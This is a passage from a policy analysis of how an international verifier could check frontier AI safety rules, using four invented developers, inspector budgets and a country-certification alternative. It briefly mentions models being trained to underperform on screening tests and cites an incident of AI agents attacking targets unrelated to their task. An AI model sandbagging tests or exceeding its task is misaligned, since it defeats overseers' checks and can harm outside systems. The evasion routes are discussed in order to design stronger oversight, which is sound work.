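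The figure of 10^24 comes from a range of proposals: *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 costs about $1.4 million, which a small company can afford but a student can't. At the yearly efficiency gain assumed earlier, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would still need more than 10^24 for about two and a half years. A low threshold does little harm here because crossing it requires only a notice and a screening test.

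The screening test then identifies which models need closer attention, since computing power is a poor guide to ability. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that supports screening first. A model that cannot do a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it on a test may still be of little use to a real attacker. A simple screening test can therefore clear weak models, while stronger ones go on to a fuller test. A developer could train its model to do badly on the screening test, so inspectors should repeat some screenings themselves.

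The rule covers internal use because a model can help build its successor long before anyone outside the company sees it. Amodei also cites an incident at OpenAI in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Running the required tests does not count as use, because otherwise no developer could comply.

A serious incident would mean stolen weights, a model's unauthorised entry into an outside system, or a death. The US-China incident channel, which has no definition of its own, could use this one too. The 15 days match California's normal deadline, so an American company could send the same report to California and the verifier. Fifteen days is far too long to wait when an AI system is still spreading, so the developer should also telephone the verifier at once if an incident is under way.

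Passing would show that a model met the agreed standard but would not prove that the model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet provide confident assurance of safety, as Scholefield and colleagues note. The verifier should therefore report only that the model "passed the agreed tests".

### The four developers

All four are invented:

- The American company has 5,000 employees and publishes a safety framework. It has three covered models, one of which it uses only internally, and has admitted embedded evaluators.
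- The Chinese company publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and files its safety tests with its government. It has two covered models that it has not yet released.
- The state programme runs one covered military model in a data centre with 20,480 chips. It says that it trained the model elsewhere and does no large training at this site.
- The start-up has thirty employees and works in a country with no evaluation institute. It spent $2 million on rented chips last year, mostly to adapt an open Chinese model to find software flaws. The result is a covered model.

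The verifier has 40 inspector-weeks a year, roughly one person's working time. A real verifier would need far more, but the small number makes the choices easy to follow.

### First run: everyone owes the same evidence

In the first version of the rule, each developer must publish its full test results, let foreign inspectors query its models, keep its weights secret and spend $1 million a year on outside tests. Each developer receives ten inspector-weeks.

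The rule overburdens the start-up. The tests would cost half as much as all its computing, while for the American company they would cost less than 1 percent as much as a single run of 10^26 operations. If the paperwork needs four full-time employees, that is 13 percent of the start-up's staff and 0.08 percent of the American company's. Inspectors would also have ten weeks to examine the start-up's one model, but about three weeks for each of the American company's models.

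The state programme refuses to join. A foreign inspector who could question a military model would learn what it can do and where it fails, and no government is likely to allow that. The Chinese company probably refuses too, because it attracts users by publishing its weights and would have to stop. Its government might also forbid it from publishing results it now files confidentially.

Once the Chinese company refuses, the American company's condition is no longer met, so it can leave too. The start-up may stay because the foreign customers it needs ask for proof. The verifier would then spend its year inspecting the smallest of the four developers.

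The governments could instead weaken the common duties until all four developers accepted them. Each developer might only have to file one page stating that it had run some tests. But nobody would check the page, so any of them could break the rule without much risk.

### Second run: the same pass marks, different evidence

In the second version, the thresholds and pass marks stay the same for everyone, but the developers differ in how they show that they have met them.

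| Developer | What it declares | To whom | Who checks | Inspector-weeks | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | All covered models, test results, total computing power and incidents | The verifier in full, and the public in summary | Embedded evaluators, with inspectors repeating some tests | 9 | Declared models met the rule, and a search found no others |
| Chinese company | The same facts | Its regulator, which passes them to the verifier in confidence | Inspectors, on the company's premises | 13 | Declared models met the rule, but there may be others |
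| State programme | Number of chips and covered models, test dates, and incidents that could affect other countries | The verifier and the other government | Its own government tests the model, and inspectors check the hardware | 11 | No sign of large training at the declared site, but the verifier cannot tell whether the model passed |
| Start-up | Its model, the model it started from, its computing bills and incidents | The verifier | A foreign institute runs the tests, and inspectors repeat some | 3 | The model met the rule, and the bills leave no room for a second large run |

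The remaining four weeks are a reserve for visits drawn by lot and for urgent questions. The other 36 come from adding up the work at each developer:

| Weeks spent on | American company | Chinese company | State programme | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating safety tests | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Watching the staged thefts | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Looking for undeclared models and runs | 4 | 5 | 11 | 1 |

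Inspectors spend one week on each model that an independent evaluator has already tested, and three weeks on any other. Tests by a developer's own government don't count as independent, because the government may want to protect a leading domestic company. The verifier must also approve the embedded evaluators and investigate if a company dismisses them, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

China could complain that its company gets 13 weeks of inspection and the American one only 9. The verifier can answer by publishing the formula. If the American company sent its evaluators away, testing its three models would take nine weeks instead of three and the search would take an extra week, so its total would rise to 16 weeks. If the Chinese company admitted approved evaluators, testing would take two weeks instead of six and the search four instead of five, so its total would fall to 8 weeks.

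#### Looking for what the developers left out

The verifier spends the American company's four weeks conducting interviews and comparing the company's chips with its declared work. Embedded evaluators, who have spent the year in the building, can report whether staff mentioned other models. The company could still hide a training run by overstating how much computing power its customers used, so the verifier can conclude only that a search found no other models. The Chinese company has no embedded evaluators, so its review lasts a week longer, but the verifier's conclusion is still weaker.

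At the state programme, inspectors never see the model. The data centre divides its chips into 160 groups of 128 and restricts the connections between them to prevent large training runs. Eight secretly connected groups would have 1,024 chips, enough for a run of 10^24 operations in about 28 days. Inspectors can check five groups a week, so they check 50 randomly chosen groups over ten weeks and spend the last week counting chips. Checking 50 groups gives them about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight.

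Secrecy prevents the verifier from learning whether the military model passed its safety tests, and more inspector-weeks would not change that. The verifier therefore marks that duty "cannot tell". It can still ask the government to let a separate office run the tests, with staff who do not report to the programme's commander.

The start-up has almost no capacity to report, but it is the easiest to check for completeness because its activities are small enough to add up. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 million pays for a million chip-hours, or about 1.44 × 10^24 operations. Its declared run used 1.2 × 10^24, leaving too little for another run above the notice threshold. A secret backer could have paid for more chips, so the inspector should also ask large cloud providers whether they have served the company.

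#### Who gains, who loses and who escapes

The tiers help the start-up most. A common fund pays for the foreign institute's tests, and the company keeps its bills on file and answers questions. But a company with one product may run out of money while the institute works through a queue, so the testers need a deadline too, perhaps 30 days. Large developers also dislike long reviews. After industry objected, an American order in June 2026 set the review period before release at 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

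The Chinese company loses the most under this rule. If testers can remove its model's safeguards, it is not allowed to publish the weights, while its American rival can sell access to an equally capable model. The Chinese company could fairly say that a neutral rule favours closed models. The difference is defensible because nobody can recall weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, but the company still loses business. It could offer the model on its own computers instead, under the same conditions as the American company.

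Outside inspectors cannot test models in the state programme, so a company whose model failed its tests could evade the rule by transferring the model to its government's classified programme. Companies should therefore have to declare every transfer of a covered model, including transfers to their own government. The verifier would then know that the model had moved, but not what happened to it afterwards.

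The state programme may still refuse to join on these terms, because the location and size of a military data centre are themselves secret. Its government is more likely to agree if the other side's programme accepts the same inspection in the same month. If both refuse, the rule can start with the three civilian developers, and the verifier should say publicly that it knows nothing about the military programmes.

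The pass marks are identical, but the verification has gaps, so whether the American company would accept the rule as "identical and verifiable" depends on how much it could lose if a rival cheats. Waiting 30 days for tests would set it back by a month at most, while freezing its research for two years could lose it its entire lead. Amodei similarly thinks that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The evidence in this example could probably support a testing rule, but it is much too weak to support a long freeze.

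### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes a different design. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's laws and regulators met a common standard, and certify the country rather than its companies. Other states could then refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The paper also suggests a threshold of around 10^24 operations for notification or regulation, which is in the middle of the range that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

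The model for this is aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. In the example, China's regulator already receives the Chinese company's files, so the verifier could assess the regulator while the company's secrets stay in China. With three countries to assess, the verifier could spend about 13 weeks on each, and the number of assessments would not grow every time someone founded another AI company.

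But certification would hurt the start-up first. Its country could not qualify because it has no evaluation institute, so the start-up would lose customers and chips even if its model had passed every test. Mexican airlines faced a similar problem in May 2021, when American regulators found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards. Until September 2023 the airlines could not add routes to the United States, however well they maintained their aircraft.

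The rule would be hard to enforce against the Chinese company. China's 2024 testing standard has no numerical test for help with biological weapons, so a strict certifier would have to reject China. Other countries would then have to block a wide range of goods from one of the world's largest exporters, and few would do it. The United States might not qualify either, since it relies heavily on state laws and voluntary promises. If the certifier passed both countries for fear of failing them, its certification would guarantee very little. An import ban would also do little about open weights, which anyone can download from abroad.

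The proposal covers only civilian AI, so the state programme would be entirely exempt. Extending the proposal to state programmes would not help much, because the regulator and the programme would belong to the same government. The IAEA has the same difficulty with national nuclear authorities.

Certification would work better for saving inspectors' time than for replacing them. A certified regulator could handle notices and screening tests for all the developers in its country, while international inspectors kept the right to examine any covered model. The start-up could apply to a certified regulator abroad so that it could sell its product while its own government built an institute.
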